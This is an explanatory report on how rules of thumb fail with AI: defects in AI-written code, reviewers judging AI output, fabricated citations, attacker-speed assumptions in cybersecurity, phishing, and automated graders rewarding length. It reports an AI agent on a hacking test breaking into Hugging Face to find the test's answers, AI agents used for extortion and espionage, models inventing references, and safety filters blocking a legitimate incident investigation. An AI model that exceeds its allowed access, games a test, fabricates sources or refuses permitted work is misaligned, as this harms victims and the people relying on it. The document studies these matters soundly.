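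A low guessing rate also doesn't mean a model knows much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had the third-lowest rate, at 8%. And a model that declines trivia questions may still not mark the doubtful parts of a longer piece. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI-written code changes look equally confident in their risky and safe parts. It adds that reviewers can learn a colleague's weak spots over time, while a model's abilities are uneven and partly random.

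### Defects in human and AI code

Researchers can compare human and AI code directly because many human-written functions come with a short description of what they do, which can also be given to a model. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compared 507,044 Python and Java functions from public projects with versions written by ChatGPT, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder.

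They used static-analysis tools to look for problems in the code. These tools examine code without running it and warn when it breaks a rule. They applied 350 rules to the Python code and 226 to the Java code, and used a separate tool for security. To compare the languages, they grouped the warnings by the kind of correction needed, such as changing how a function assigns values, checks for errors, or connects to other code.

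In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) added 280,518 functions in C, a language in which programmers manage the computer's memory themselves. For C, they replaced ChatGPT with another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20B. The Python and Java results come from the earlier study, so the new study extends it but doesn't independently confirm it.

| | People | OpenAI model | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
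|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions with a defect warning | 55% | 39% | 61% | 62% |
| Java functions with a defect warning | 34% | 35% | 70% | 27% |
| C functions with a defect warning | 46% | 42% | 49% | 46% |
| Python functions with a security warning | 5.6% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 5.7% |
| Java functions with a security warning | 3.0% | 8.2% | 19.6% | 6.1% |
| C functions with a security warning | 8.9% | 9.4% | 9.1% | 6.7% |
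| Warnings about unused inputs, Python | 27,000 | 33,000 | 112,000 | 213,000 |
| Warnings about unused inputs, C | 17,000 | 23,000 | 88,000 | 53,000 |

The models differ from each other at least as much as they differ from people, so "AI code" has no single defect rate. The kinds of defect differ more consistently between people and models. Nearly half of all warnings about human Python code were about functions that used parts of a program marked as internal. In Java, people's most common problem was control flow with too many branches. The models more often wrote functions that accept an input and never use it, or left in code that prints debugging messages.

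The types of security warning differed too. In Python, ChatGPT's code triggered about 13,400 warnings that an attacker might be able to run commands on the computer, compared with 2,200 for people's code. In C, people's code had more warnings about writing past the end of a block of memory, and more high-severity warnings overall, than code from any of the models.

These models' defects followed patterns. Two weaknesses, sensitive information in log files and leftover debugging code, made up about 66% of Qwen2.5-Coder's security warnings in Java, 62% of DeepSeek-Coder's and 42% of ChatGPT's. They also made up 49% of the warnings for people's code, so a reviewer could have searched for both whether a person or a model had written the code. Other patterns were specific to one model. DeepSeek-Coder's most common defect warning in Java was for values that never change but weren't marked as fixed.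 That warning was not among the five most common for people or for the other two models.

Reviewers often pay most attention to long or complicated functions. In Java code written by people, Improta and colleagues found that the number of branches correlated with the number of warnings at 0.49, but at only 0.13 after they accounted for length. Functions with more branches had more warnings mostly because they were longer. The models' functions were about half as long as people's. Improta and colleagues think the models often left out code that handles errors and unusual inputs, so they advise reviewers to look for what is missing from an AI-written function. They infer the omissions from the functions' size and structure, and did not test how the functions handle such inputs.

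None of these warnings is a confirmed bug. An unused input may be harmless, and neither study tested whether the functions did what their descriptions specified. The rules also come from experience with human code, so the tools can miss mistakes that people rarely make. Cotroneo and colleagues reasonably left out the rule that flags failed imports, because they were analysing functions outside their original programs. That rule would have caught imports of libraries that don't exist, one of the errors most characteristic of AI.

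Some of the differences may also come from the information each author had. The human functions were part of working projects, while the models were given only a description and the function's first line. A model can hardly misuse the internal parts of a program it wasn't given, and the description and first line may not show why a function has a particular input. Improta and colleagues attribute the differences to authorship, but a person given the same information might also have left inputs unused.

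The models are also old, with the ChatGPT code dating from April 2023. Improta and colleagues therefore also tried Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May 2026, on 600 of the tasks. Most of the differences between the older models' code and human code had disappeared. Claude's functions were nearly as long as people's in Python and Java and about four-fifths as long in C. Its code triggered 933 defect warnings, compared with 947 for the human versions, and the mix of defects was similar.

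Claude's code still triggered security warnings on more of the tasks than people's code did (30% versus 23%), with the clearest gap in Python. But the researchers had chosen tasks on which at least two of the older models had shared a type of defect or vulnerability. If newer models still have some of those weaknesses, the choice of tasks exaggerates Claude's disadvantage. The results are also weak evidence of how often Claude or people make such mistakes in ordinary work.

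### Reading code that carries an AI label

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reviewers read code more carefully when they are told that AI wrote it. In the study, 32 software practitioners reviewed four short Python files while a device tracked their eyes. People had written the underlying code before October 2021, and the researchers had planted faults in it. The researchers labelled certain passages as the work of an invented AI tool, showing each label to some reviewers but not to others.

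Reviewers spent longer looking at labelled code, about 15 seconds (60%) longer on one 25-line passage. Many said they had read the labelled code more thoroughly. Shorter eye jumps between points usually indicate closer reading, but the jumps stayed about the same length.

The experiment can't show whether the extra time helped, because Khojah and colleagues did not measure how many faults each reviewer found. Also, only the labelled version included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code. Fourteen reviewers said they used the prompt, so they may have spent part of the extra time comparing it with the code.

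The reviewers disagreed about what mistakes to expect. Twenty said they applied the same criteria to all the code. Among the rest, those who trusted AI more tended to look for poor style, while those who trusted it less looked for faulty logic. One game developer said that a person probably has a reason for writing strangely complex code, but that the same code from an AI just seems strange. A reviewer who thinks this way gives the human author credit for effort, much as the readers of long bug reports did.

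In another experiment, reported in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge whether assertions were correct. An assertion is a line of code that states something that must be true of a function's result and makes the program report an error if it isn't. The researchers chose one correct and one incorrect assertion for each of 26 functions, all generated by GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4.

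Programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. Their average confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. If half of all assertions are correct, one that a programmer approves has only a 59% chance of being correct.

One function returned the numbers that two lists have in common, listing each once. The incorrect assertion kept duplicates, so it would fail on correct output whenever a shared number appeared twice in the first list. Only 10% of the programmers who saw it noticed the error, while 92% of those who saw the correct assertion approved it.

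Programmers who spotted an incorrect assertion took 123 seconds on average, and those who accepted one took 97. Comments explaining the assertions didn't improve accuracy. When a comment left out one of the assertion's conditions, programmers were right 54% of the time, compared with 63% when there was no comment, and they were more confident. That drop could be chance, but programmers did significantly worse with these comments than with exact ones. Experience with Python made no detectable difference.

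Kaufman and colleagues didn't include any assertions written by people, so programmers may be just as bad at judging those. Their result is still a problem for anyone who relies on human review to catch AI errors, because a wrong line can look right to someone searching for mistakes. In ten further interviews, programmers who rejected an assertion had usually thought of a specific case where it would fail, often to confirm an earlier suspicion. When they used intuition, they were wrong seven times out of twelve.

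Professionals say they have already changed how they review. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries about pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. Of the respondents, 65% said they initially trust AI-written pull requests less than human-written ones. The table shows how often respondents gave certain answers about each kind.

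| | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Trust depends on familiarity with that part of the software | 73% | 44% |
| May verify difficult logic by trusting the author's reasoning, or AI output that passes tests | 53% | 15% |
| Tests of the risky behaviour are what most often justify approval | 41% | 24% |
| Own reasoning through critical cases is what most often justifies approval | 29% | 55% |
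| Would block a change if part of it remained uncertain | 19% | 44% |

The first two rows are not exact comparisons, because familiarity refers to the author in one column and to the person who prompted the AI in the other. Still, the practitioners seem to know that an author's record is less informative than it used to be. Of the 158 who said AI-written changes were harder to approve, 29% mentioned code that looks right but isn't, and 41% mentioned code that doesn't fit the rest of the project.

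The assertion experiment shows that reviewers' own reasoning can be badly wrong, though it is reasonable for them to rely on it instead of trusting the author. Reviewers at work can also run the code, and the survey's respondents said they gave this higher priority when AI had written the code. However, nobody observed them doing so, and the eye-tracking study found that people's descriptions of their own reviewing didn't quite match their behaviour. Rahman and colleagues also describe an experiment by Singh and others in which an AI label had no detectable effect on whether 385 developers accepted a change. The developers accepted more incorrect changes when the code was more complex.

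Survey researchers now have to check whether a person wrote the answers. Heander and colleagues ran a similar survey and discarded 54 of the 97 responses because they appeared to come from an LLM. Rahman and colleagues screened their responses for consent and completeness. They recruited many participants by direct email, which probably reduced the problem, but they also posted the survey on LinkedIn, as Heander's team had done.

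### References to works that don't exist

Referees check whether a manuscript cites the right work and describes it fairly. They seldom check whether the cited work exists, because a human author rarely has a reason to invent a reference. Someone who cites a paper has usually read it, or at least copied the entry from another reference list. The mistakes in human authors' references tend to be misspelt names and wrong years, which a referee can safely ignore.

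An LLM can cite an article that doesn't exist, giving it a plausible title, real researchers' names and a suitable journal. The reference looks like all the others, and a referee who searches for it and finds nothing may assume that the author mistyped the title. The invented function in the curl report was a similar fabrication, but running software can expose such errors. A program that imports a non-existent library fails when someone runs it, whereas an invented reference causes no visible failure in a paper.

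In January 2026, GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, reported finding at least 100 invented references in about 50 of the 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Each of these papers, roughly 1% of the total, had passed peer review by several experts. GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding such cases, but anyone can verify them by looking for the cited works. An invented reference shows that nobody, including the authors, had checked that entry, though it doesn't prove that the paper's results are wrong.

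Courts encountered the problem earlier, in 2023, when a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted a brief citing decisions ChatGPT had made up. By November 2025 the legal researcher Damien Charlotin had collected more than 500 cases worldwide in which courts dealt with AI-invented material, mostly false citations.

The two counts can't show whether lawyers or scientists cite invented references more often, because these are probably more likely to be caught in court than at a journal. Looking up a reference takes about the same time in either place, but the incentives differ. A lawyer has a strong reason to look up every decision the other side cites, and a judge who relies on a false one risks an embarrassing reversal. In peer review, there is no opposing side to check the references, and a referee gains little from spending an evening on them.

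## Do defenders' assumptions about attackers' speed, patience and mistakes still hold?

Until recently, the most damaging intrusions into computer networks usually needed a person at a keyboard, and many ordinary security practices depend on that person's limits. A company with nobody on duty on Sunday, for example, is assuming that an intruder won't get far before Monday.

| What defenders expect of a human intruder | Practice that depends on it |
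|---|---|
| Stops to read, decide and type between steps | Deadlines that give staff half an hour or more to handle an alert |
| Sleeps and takes days off | Fewer staff at night and on weekends |
| Gives up on tedious work | Obstacles that slow an intruder without stopping them, and forgotten systems that nobody secures |
| Rarely combines several small weaknesses | Repair lists that start with the most severe flaw |
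| Makes an effort only for valuable victims | Light protection for small organisations |
| Enters fairly few commands, each for a reason | Investigators who reconstruct an intrusion by reading the logs |
| Writes clumsy messages | Advice to look for spelling errors in suspicious emails |

Some of these were never safe bets. A criminal gang can choose to attack on a Saturday precisely because few people are at work.

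The idea that small victims are fairly safe comes from economics. The security researcher Cormac Herley has distinguished attacks that cost almost nothing per extra victim, such as a mass email, from targeted attacks that take fresh work each time. A targeted attack pays only if

chance of success × value of the victim > cost of the attack.

Suppose an intruder's time on one company is worth $2,000 and the chance of success is 5% (both figures are invented). The company is worth attacking only if the intruder can get more than $40,000 out of it. If an AI agent does the same work for $100, that threshold falls to $2,000, and far more organisations become worth attacking. Language models similarly reduced the effort of writing tailored job applications.

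A case that Anthropic disclosed in August 2025 partly fits this argument. According to SmarterArticles' *No Attacker, No Provider* (2026), one person used the company's programming agent, Claude Code, to steal data from 17 organisations in about three months. The agent also helped to write ransom demands matched to each victim's ability to pay. The case is evidence that one person can now do the work of a team. But some of the demands exceeded half a million dollars, so it is not evidence that criminals have started to tailor attacks to small businesses.

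### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026 an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agent ran on OpenAI models that were taking a test of hacking skills. Fortune (2026) reports that the models were looking for the test's answers in Hugging Face's datasets. OpenAI said the models had no malicious intent.

The company later recovered 17,613 of the agent's actions, according to Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* (2026). The first came at 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the last at 14:14 on 13 July. The daily counts in the table come from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), and the hourly rates are calculated from those counts.

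| Day (UTC) | Recovered actions | Actions per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July | 3,779 | 175 |
| Friday 10 July | 1,135 | 47 |
| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 | 320 |
| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 | 162 |
| Monday 13 July | 1,130 | 79 |

The agent took about two-thirds of its actions on the weekend, which made up 45% of the time. It averaged one action every 22 seconds over 108 hours. A person typing commands could keep up that pace for an hour, but not for the whole period. On these figures, the agent's endurance is more remarkable than its speed, although it worked faster than the average in bursts, and Hugging Face could count only the actions it recovered.

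Only part of this activity took place on the company's own machines. skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes the company as saying the agent spent roughly two and a half days on them.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that automated monitoring raised the alarm when an LLM that sorts the company's security signals found that several of them together pointed to an intrusion. SANS, which trains security professionals, adds that the agent's early probes were each too minor to reach the threshold for alerting staff. Such a threshold is a rule of thumb built into software, and in this case it worked badly when applied to one event at a time.

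On Thursday 16 July the company said it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", so probably nobody responded until after the weekend. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

The investigators then had to work out what the agent had done. A human intruder's log may be short enough to read, and an investigator can usually assume that each command had a purpose. The agent's log had more than 17,000 events, some of them decoys. Hugging Face used AI agents to build a timeline and separate the decoys from real damage, which took hours instead of the usual days. The team had first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team then switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own computers.

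The agent may have been less cunning than the word "decoy" suggests. SANS describes a log full of the agent's monologues and benchmark code that resembled malware, and treats these as hallucinations. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. An investigator could therefore have lost a lot of time looking for a plan behind every odd log entry.

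The incident is well documented but unusual. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, takes it as evidence of what the best models can do without extra safeguards. Criminals can't easily get such models without those safeguards, and they also have to pay for the computing.

People directed an earlier campaign, an espionage operation that Anthropic reported in November 2025, in which AI agents worked for a group it calls GTG-1002. Palo Alto Networks' *The Dawn of the Autonomous Agent* describes how the AI looked for targets, broke in, moved between machines and analysed what it found. The company, which sells security products, concludes that the adversary "no longer sleeps". But it also notes that the AI followed a script, so people had settled much of the plan beforehand. The AI took over the long stretch of work that people used to do at the keyboard.

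### The case against "machine speed"

Security companies often say that AI lets attackers move at "machine speed" and that only AI can stop them. Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017, rejects both claims in MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (September 2026).

His first argument is historical. In 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer without anyone's help, infected a tenth of the internet in under 24 hours. In 2003 another worm, SQL Slammer, doubled the number of computers it had infected every 8.5 seconds and reached almost every vulnerable one within ten minutes. An empty server connected to the internet now will probably receive hundreds of thousands of automated attempts to break into it per day.

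People still do much of the work in state espionage and in ransomware attacks on companies. A ransomware gang often automates the initial break-in, but an operator then explores the network by hand, looking for an account with more privileges. Defenders measure this stage by breakout time, which is how long an intruder takes to get from the first compromised machine to another machine or to higher privileges.

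The security company CrowdStrike put the average at 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest case at 27 seconds. Hutchins points out that the average had been falling since 2021, before ChatGPT existed. He thinks criminals could have automated most of this stage with an ordinary script, but didn't bother because their attacks were succeeding anyway. If he is right, the pauses that defenders relied on had little to do with human limits and existed because nothing forced attackers to be faster.

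The trend shows that breakout times can fall without generative AI, but it can't rule out that AI contributed after 2022. Hutchins accepts that someone could argue it did, though he sees little evidence for that. If only a few attackers used AI in 2025, their breakout times could have fallen sharply without changing the average much.

Hutchins also argues that LLMs are one of the slowest forms of automation. WannaCry could have infected hundreds of computers in the time a chatbot takes to reply to "hello". That is true, but a worm can only repeat the attack its author programmed. The dispute is about the stage where an operator has to examine an unfamiliar network and choose what to do next, so the useful comparison is between an agent and that operator. Hutchins looked for reliable measurements of the two and found none.

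He relies instead on a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model then widely regarded as the best at hacking, tried to take over a deliberately vulnerable simulated company network with no defenders. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. Hutchins estimates that each attempt cost $2,500 to $12,500, or about $8,000 to $42,000 per success, and says a criminal could hire several people for that. Those prices hardly change Herley's threshold.

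This part of the argument quickly became dated. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced on 1 December 2026 that two AI models had solved AISI's hardest test network, which had no planted flaw. The NCSC called this "a significant step up in cyber capability". Even in the older test, more computing was still bringing more success when the budget ran out. The newer result weakens Hutchins's doubts about ability more than his argument about speed, because a model that can finish an intrusion may not finish it fast.

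His practical advice doesn't depend on who is right about AI. The average breakout time is 29 minutes, so an organisation has less than that to cut the intruder off after the first alert. In many organisations an alert goes to an analyst, then to a manager, and then to another department that has to agree to disconnect anything, which can take days. If the last step alone takes 30 minutes, the average human intruder will break out before being cut off, even if an AI system reads the alert in a millisecond.

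Hutchins would have software immediately isolate a machine and lock its accounts when an alert is of a kind that is rarely false. Better still, organisations can remove the opportunity, however fast the intruder is, by storing passwords out of reach, giving every machine a different administrator password, and blocking unnecessary connections between office computers.

### Evidence from the autumn of 2026

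Hutchins also wrote that most attackers were not adopting generative AI, "at least not yet". Officials had a similar impression at the time. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), an article from 22 September, reported that software makers were issuing security fixes at record rates but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. Experts had still not seen one on 3 November, when the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned in a speech of an unprecedented rise to come (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

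Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin (2026), *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*. The two November statements are hard to reconcile. The rise may have taken weeks to show up in incident reports, or AI-assisted attacks may have increased while the total number of attacks changed little.

American agencies soon gave similar warnings. On 5 December the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) described campaigns since at least October against organisations around the world, including government and law enforcement. ("Super Intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI.) Earlier that week, the US cybersecurity agency CISA said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools (Skinner, *FBI issues new warning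 over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, 2026).

So Hutchins's claim about adoption was reasonable in September but out of date by December. It is hard to say how far out of date, because the FBI named no victims and gave no number of incidents, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026). The best available count concerns ARTEX, an open-source AI tool for testing defences that attackers began to misuse within weeks of its release in July. Between June and late November, 8,427 ARTEX control panels were visible on the internet, 90% of which first appeared after GitHub removed the tool on 8 October. Some of them belong to researchers and professional testers, so the count measures interest in the tool, not attacks.

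On most other points the agencies agree with Hutchins. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses were new, that the agents' tools gave attackers no new capability, and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The FBI also advises organisations to revoke stolen passwords and isolate machines automatically, and to have staff review the case afterwards. A company can follow that advice without deciding whether AI or better-organised criminals made attackers faster.

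They disagree about speed itself. The FBI calls AI-enabled attacks "significantly faster" than human ones, and the NCSC says attackers with AI tools work more quickly than those without. Both agencies see more incidents than almost anyone else, so their judgment is worth something, but neither gives a breakout time, so the gain could be a few minutes or most of the 29 minutes.

### Cheap persistence

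Persistence is more likely to be new. In TrustedSec's *Accuracy Through Volume of Fire*, the security consultant Justin Elze argues that the new tools succeed through the number and breadth of their attempts and don't need original methods. The NCSC similarly says that the tools search exhaustively, learn from failures immediately, and are cheap to run on many targets. Cheap open models and illegal resellers of commercial ones have lowered the price, which weakens Hutchins's cost estimate.

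A little arithmetic shows why this can matter more than speed. If each attempt has an independent chance p of finding a way in, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is one in a thousand. Someone who gives up after 50 attempts gets in about 5% of the time. An agent that makes 5,000 attempts gets in more than 99% of the time, even if it works no faster than the person. Real attempts are not independent, because an intruder learns from each failure and many attempts fail for the same reason. But if the defenders have closed every path the intruder can try, p is zero no matter how many attempts follow. This is the best argument for Hutchins's kind of hardening.

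Obstacles that only cause delay are much weaker against AI agents. If a login page makes everyone wait ten seconds between attempts, 50 attempts take about eight minutes and 5,000 take almost 14 hours. Few people would wait that long, but an agent would. The delay then helps only if someone notices the attempts before the agent finishes.

Hutchins himself relies on human impatience when he writes that most attackers "simply give up and move on to the next target" once an organisation has good defences. That has been true of people who can earn the same money elsewhere with less trouble. An attacker who can leave an agent running doesn't have to choose between targets in the same way. The NCSC tells organisations to prepare for an attacker that "never needs a break and never gets tired of asking".

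Defenders have also relied on intruders to overlook things. The NCSC warns that intruders can now find a forgotten access key in minutes, when it might once have gone unnoticed for years. The FBI says AI-enabled attacks quickly combine several minor weaknesses to gain control of a system. An organisation that fixes weaknesses in order of severity, from "critical" to "low", may leave these minor ones for last, so the FBI recommends starting with whatever lies on a path to important systems. It also doubts the value of occasional penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break in, because these measure resistance only to "human-paced" attacks. The experts have limited time and presumably skip the same tedious work that criminals used to skip.

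Hugging Face drew a similar lesson from July. In the passage Willison quotes, the company says agents increase the number of paths an attacker can test, the speed at which they replace failed paths, and the amount of evidence defenders have to interpret. Only the second is about speed, and it concerns recovery from failure more than movement between machines.

An agent that makes thousands of attempts also makes a lot of noise. The NCSC says this makes current tools easy to detect, though future ones may be stealthier. Agents also make mistakes that a careful person might avoid. According to SANS, they can't easily tell real accounts and systems from decoys, and a login to an account that no employee uses is a very reliable alarm. SANS recommends planting such decoys widely. This relies on a weakness of current agents, much as defenders used to rely on human fatigue, so defenders may need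 to check periodically that agents still have it.

For now, people are still involved in most of these attacks. According to ThreatRoundup, they pick the targets and supervise the agents. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to change the speed, scale and efficiency of attacks but not their goals. Assumptions about attackers' goals are therefore holding up better than assumptions about how much work attackers will do to achieve them.

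### Spelling errors in phishing messages

A phishing message is meant to trick its reader into revealing a password or opening a harmful file. Security training has long taught staff to look for bad spelling and odd phrasing. The advice made sense when many senders wrote poor English and sent the same text to millions of people.

Some of the clumsiness may also have been deliberate. Herley argues that a fraudster who must answer every reply in person benefits from an implausible message, because only the most trusting people write back. A language model can answer all the replies at almost no cost, so the fraudster no longer needs to put off sceptics.

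Spelling mistakes were already an unreliable cue before language models were widely available. Emotet, a criminal network that had infected 1.6 million computers by the time police shut it down in January 2021, stole its victims' email and used it to write to their contacts. Hutchins describes how later versions found conversations that a victim had not yet answered and replied in the victim's name. The recipient saw a familiar address and a subject they had raised themselves, and checking the spelling would not have helped.

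AI lets attackers write a fresh, well-informed message to each person without stealing their correspondence first. According to an NCSC assessment summarised in Electronic Specifier's *NCSC warns that AI will lead to more cyber attacks*, generative AI is already making phishing more convincing, and the NCSC expects attackers to produce highly tailored messages in large numbers. The assessment is an intelligence agency's judgment, not an experiment, so it doesn't show how many more people fall for such messages.

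Errors in a message can still be a reason for suspicion. The danger is that staff who learned to look for errors may assume, without noticing, that an error-free message is safe. A personal detail can reassure them further, just as a tailored proposal reassured employers on Freelancer.com.

There is little data on how often criminals use AI to write phishing messages. The law firm Mishcon de Reya had seen better-written phishing messages in its own work, but it reports that the use of AI for phishing fell by 8.6% in Anthropic's data on misuse of its models. The firm suggests that attackers have moved on to more valuable uses. However, Anthropic's data cover only its own models, and someone who only wants a fluent email can get one from almost any other model.

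## What happens when these rules of thumb are built into automated graders?

Hugging Face's alert threshold was a rule of thumb built into software. Testing companies, AI developers and survey firms also turn experts' rules into automated graders, which are programs that score work. Some count features of a text, and others are language models that apply a rubric. A referee who starts to distrust polished prose can stop giving credit for it halfway through a pile of manuscripts, but an automated grader keeps counting it until someone changes the grader.

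### How a cue gets into a grader

Developers usually build these graders by asking experts what they look for in good work and turning the answers into features that software can count or items on a rubric. They then compare the grader's scores with experts' scores on work by people. If the scores agree, they put the grader to use, and eventually it scores work by AI.

The testing company ETS uses an automated grader called e-rater to score essays for the GRE, an American exam for graduate school. Good essays are well organised and well developed, so e-rater measures organisation by the logarithm of the number of discourse units, such as a thesis or a supporting point, and development by the logarithm of their average length. These add up to the logarithm of the essay's total length, so a longer essay always scores higher on at least one of them.

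E-rater agrees well with human raters on human-written work. *Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) compares its scores with human ratings on the GRE and on Praxis, a set of exams for teachers. The median e-rater score equalled the human rating at every level except 6, the highest.

Such agreement doesn't show whether a grader measures substance or only cues that accompany it. Suppose a rubric gives up to 6 points for cues (structure, length, references and terminology) and up to 4 for substance. Suppose also that people always earn as many points for cues as for substance, because those who know the subject know its terms and literature.

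| Answer | Cue points (of 6) | Substance points (of 4) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak human answer | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Good human answer | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| AI answer | 6 | 1 | 7 |

The AI answer scores higher than the good human answer with a third of its substance. On human answers, the rubric ranks perfectly because the total is always twice the substance score. A rubric with only the cue points or only the substance points would put the human answers in the same order. All three would agree with an expert who reads for substance alone, so the developers can't tell from human answers which kind they have built.

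Real answers never fit a pattern this exactly. Validating a grader on human work does expose cues that are unrelated to quality, but it can't expose a cue that accompanies quality only in human work.

The agreement itself can also look better than it is. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 language models as judges of chatbot answers. They used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

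κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

On MT-Bench, a widely used set of answer pairs that people have compared, a judge with 85% raw agreement had a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of only about 0.48. Chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70 if the two verdicts were equally likely, and the raw figure also leaves out pairs that people called a tie. A good score on one benchmark also didn't guarantee a good score on another, even without any change of author. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, where the labels depend on correctness instead of people's preferences.

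### Measurement invariance

The property that the invented rubric lacks is measurement invariance, which means that equally good work gets the same expected score whichever group produced it. For people and AI, this requires

expected score (quality q, human author) = expected score (quality q, AI author)

for every level of quality q. The formal definition that Sühr and colleagues use is stricter, and requires the whole distribution of scores to be the same at each level.

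In the example, a human answer with s substance points scores 2s, and an AI answer with the same substance and full cue points scores 6 + s. The AI answer's lead shrinks from 5 points when both have 1 point of substance to 2 points when both have 4, so deducting a fixed number of points from AI answers would not fix the rubric.

Researchers usually test for invariance with confirmatory factor analysis. They treat the score on each item as

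Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢ × ξ + εᵢ,

where ξ is the hidden quality, λᵢ is how strongly item i responds to it, αᵢ is the item's starting level and εᵢ is noise. They then estimate α and λ for both groups and check whether the values differ by more than chance. If the λs differ, the items have different weights in the two groups. If the αs differ, according to *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), nobody can directly compare the groups' total scores. The invented rubric fails both checks, since its total starts at 0 and rises by 2 per point of substance for people, but starts at 6 and rises by 1 for AI.

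A simpler check is to have experts score human and AI work without knowing who wrote it, then compare the grader's scores for work the experts rated equally. But if the experts favor the same cues as the grader, the grader will look fair when it isn't.

### Essay scorers and AI-written essays

People were fooling automated essay scorers long before ChatGPT. In 2014, Les Perelman, a former director of writing at MIT, worked with students on BABEL, a program that produced grammatical nonsense full of rare words, and commercial scoring software gave its essays high marks. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, review studies in which writers raised their scores by repeating whole paragraphs or adding phrases such as "on the other hand". These tricks required someone who set out to cheat, whereas a language model produces long, fluent, well-organised essays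 even when nobody is trying to fool the scorer.

For *Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment* (2024), Zhong, Hao and colleagues had ten models write 2,000 essays on two GRE topics. Professional GRE raters scored the essays from 0 to 6 without knowing that AI had written them, and e-rater also scored them. The table shows the average scores for four of the models.

| Model | Human raters | e-rater |
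|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | 4.78 | 5.08 |
| GPT-4o | 4.67 | 5.32 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.17 | 4.96 |
| Llama 1 13B | 1.82 | 4.04 |

E-rater gave higher average scores than the human raters did for all ten models. The gap was between 0.3 and 0.8 points for nine of them and more than 2 points for the first Llama. Human raters gave 78% of that model's essays a 2 or less, while e-rater gave about the same share a 4 or more.

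Comparing e-rater with raters on both human and AI essays comes close to a direct test of measurement invariance. For human GRE essays that raters scored 2, e-rater's median score was also 2. For Llama's essays, the raters' average was 1.82 and e-rater's was 4.04. The figures for human essays come from a different study and are medians, but that can hardly explain a difference of 2 points. Zhong and colleagues think counting language features is enough for human essays but not for essays with almost faultless language and shallow content.

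The program still ranked the models in roughly the same order as the raters did. A grader can therefore be usable for comparing AI systems with one another but misleading for comparing them with students or a pass mark.

Other graders err in the opposite direction and favour human writing. *When Automated Assessment Meets Automated Content Generation* (2023) applied several scorers to 15,437 human essays and 3,023 by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The older scorers, which relied on counted features or earlier neural networks, rated the human essays considerably higher. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), human markers gave essays by students and by AI almost the same average, 66.2 and 66.4. Language models marking the same essays gave the AI-written ones lower scores in nearly every condition. But *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026)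 cites a 2025 study in which scorers based on language models favoured GPT's text. A school can't predict from the type of grader whether AI essays will gain or lose, so it has to test its own grader.

### Language models that judge answers

Developers now often use one language model to judge another's answers, because human evaluation is slow and expensive. AlpacaEval, an early and popular test of this kind, uses a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo to compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with a fixed baseline model's answers. The score is the model's win rate against the baseline.

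In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) measured how much length alone could change a model's win rate by telling models either to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. The baseline model should win 50% of the time against itself, but it won 22.9% when concise and 64.3% when detailed.

To correct for this, they fitted a statistical model to the judge's verdicts:

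log-odds of a win = model's quality + effect of length + effect of the instruction.

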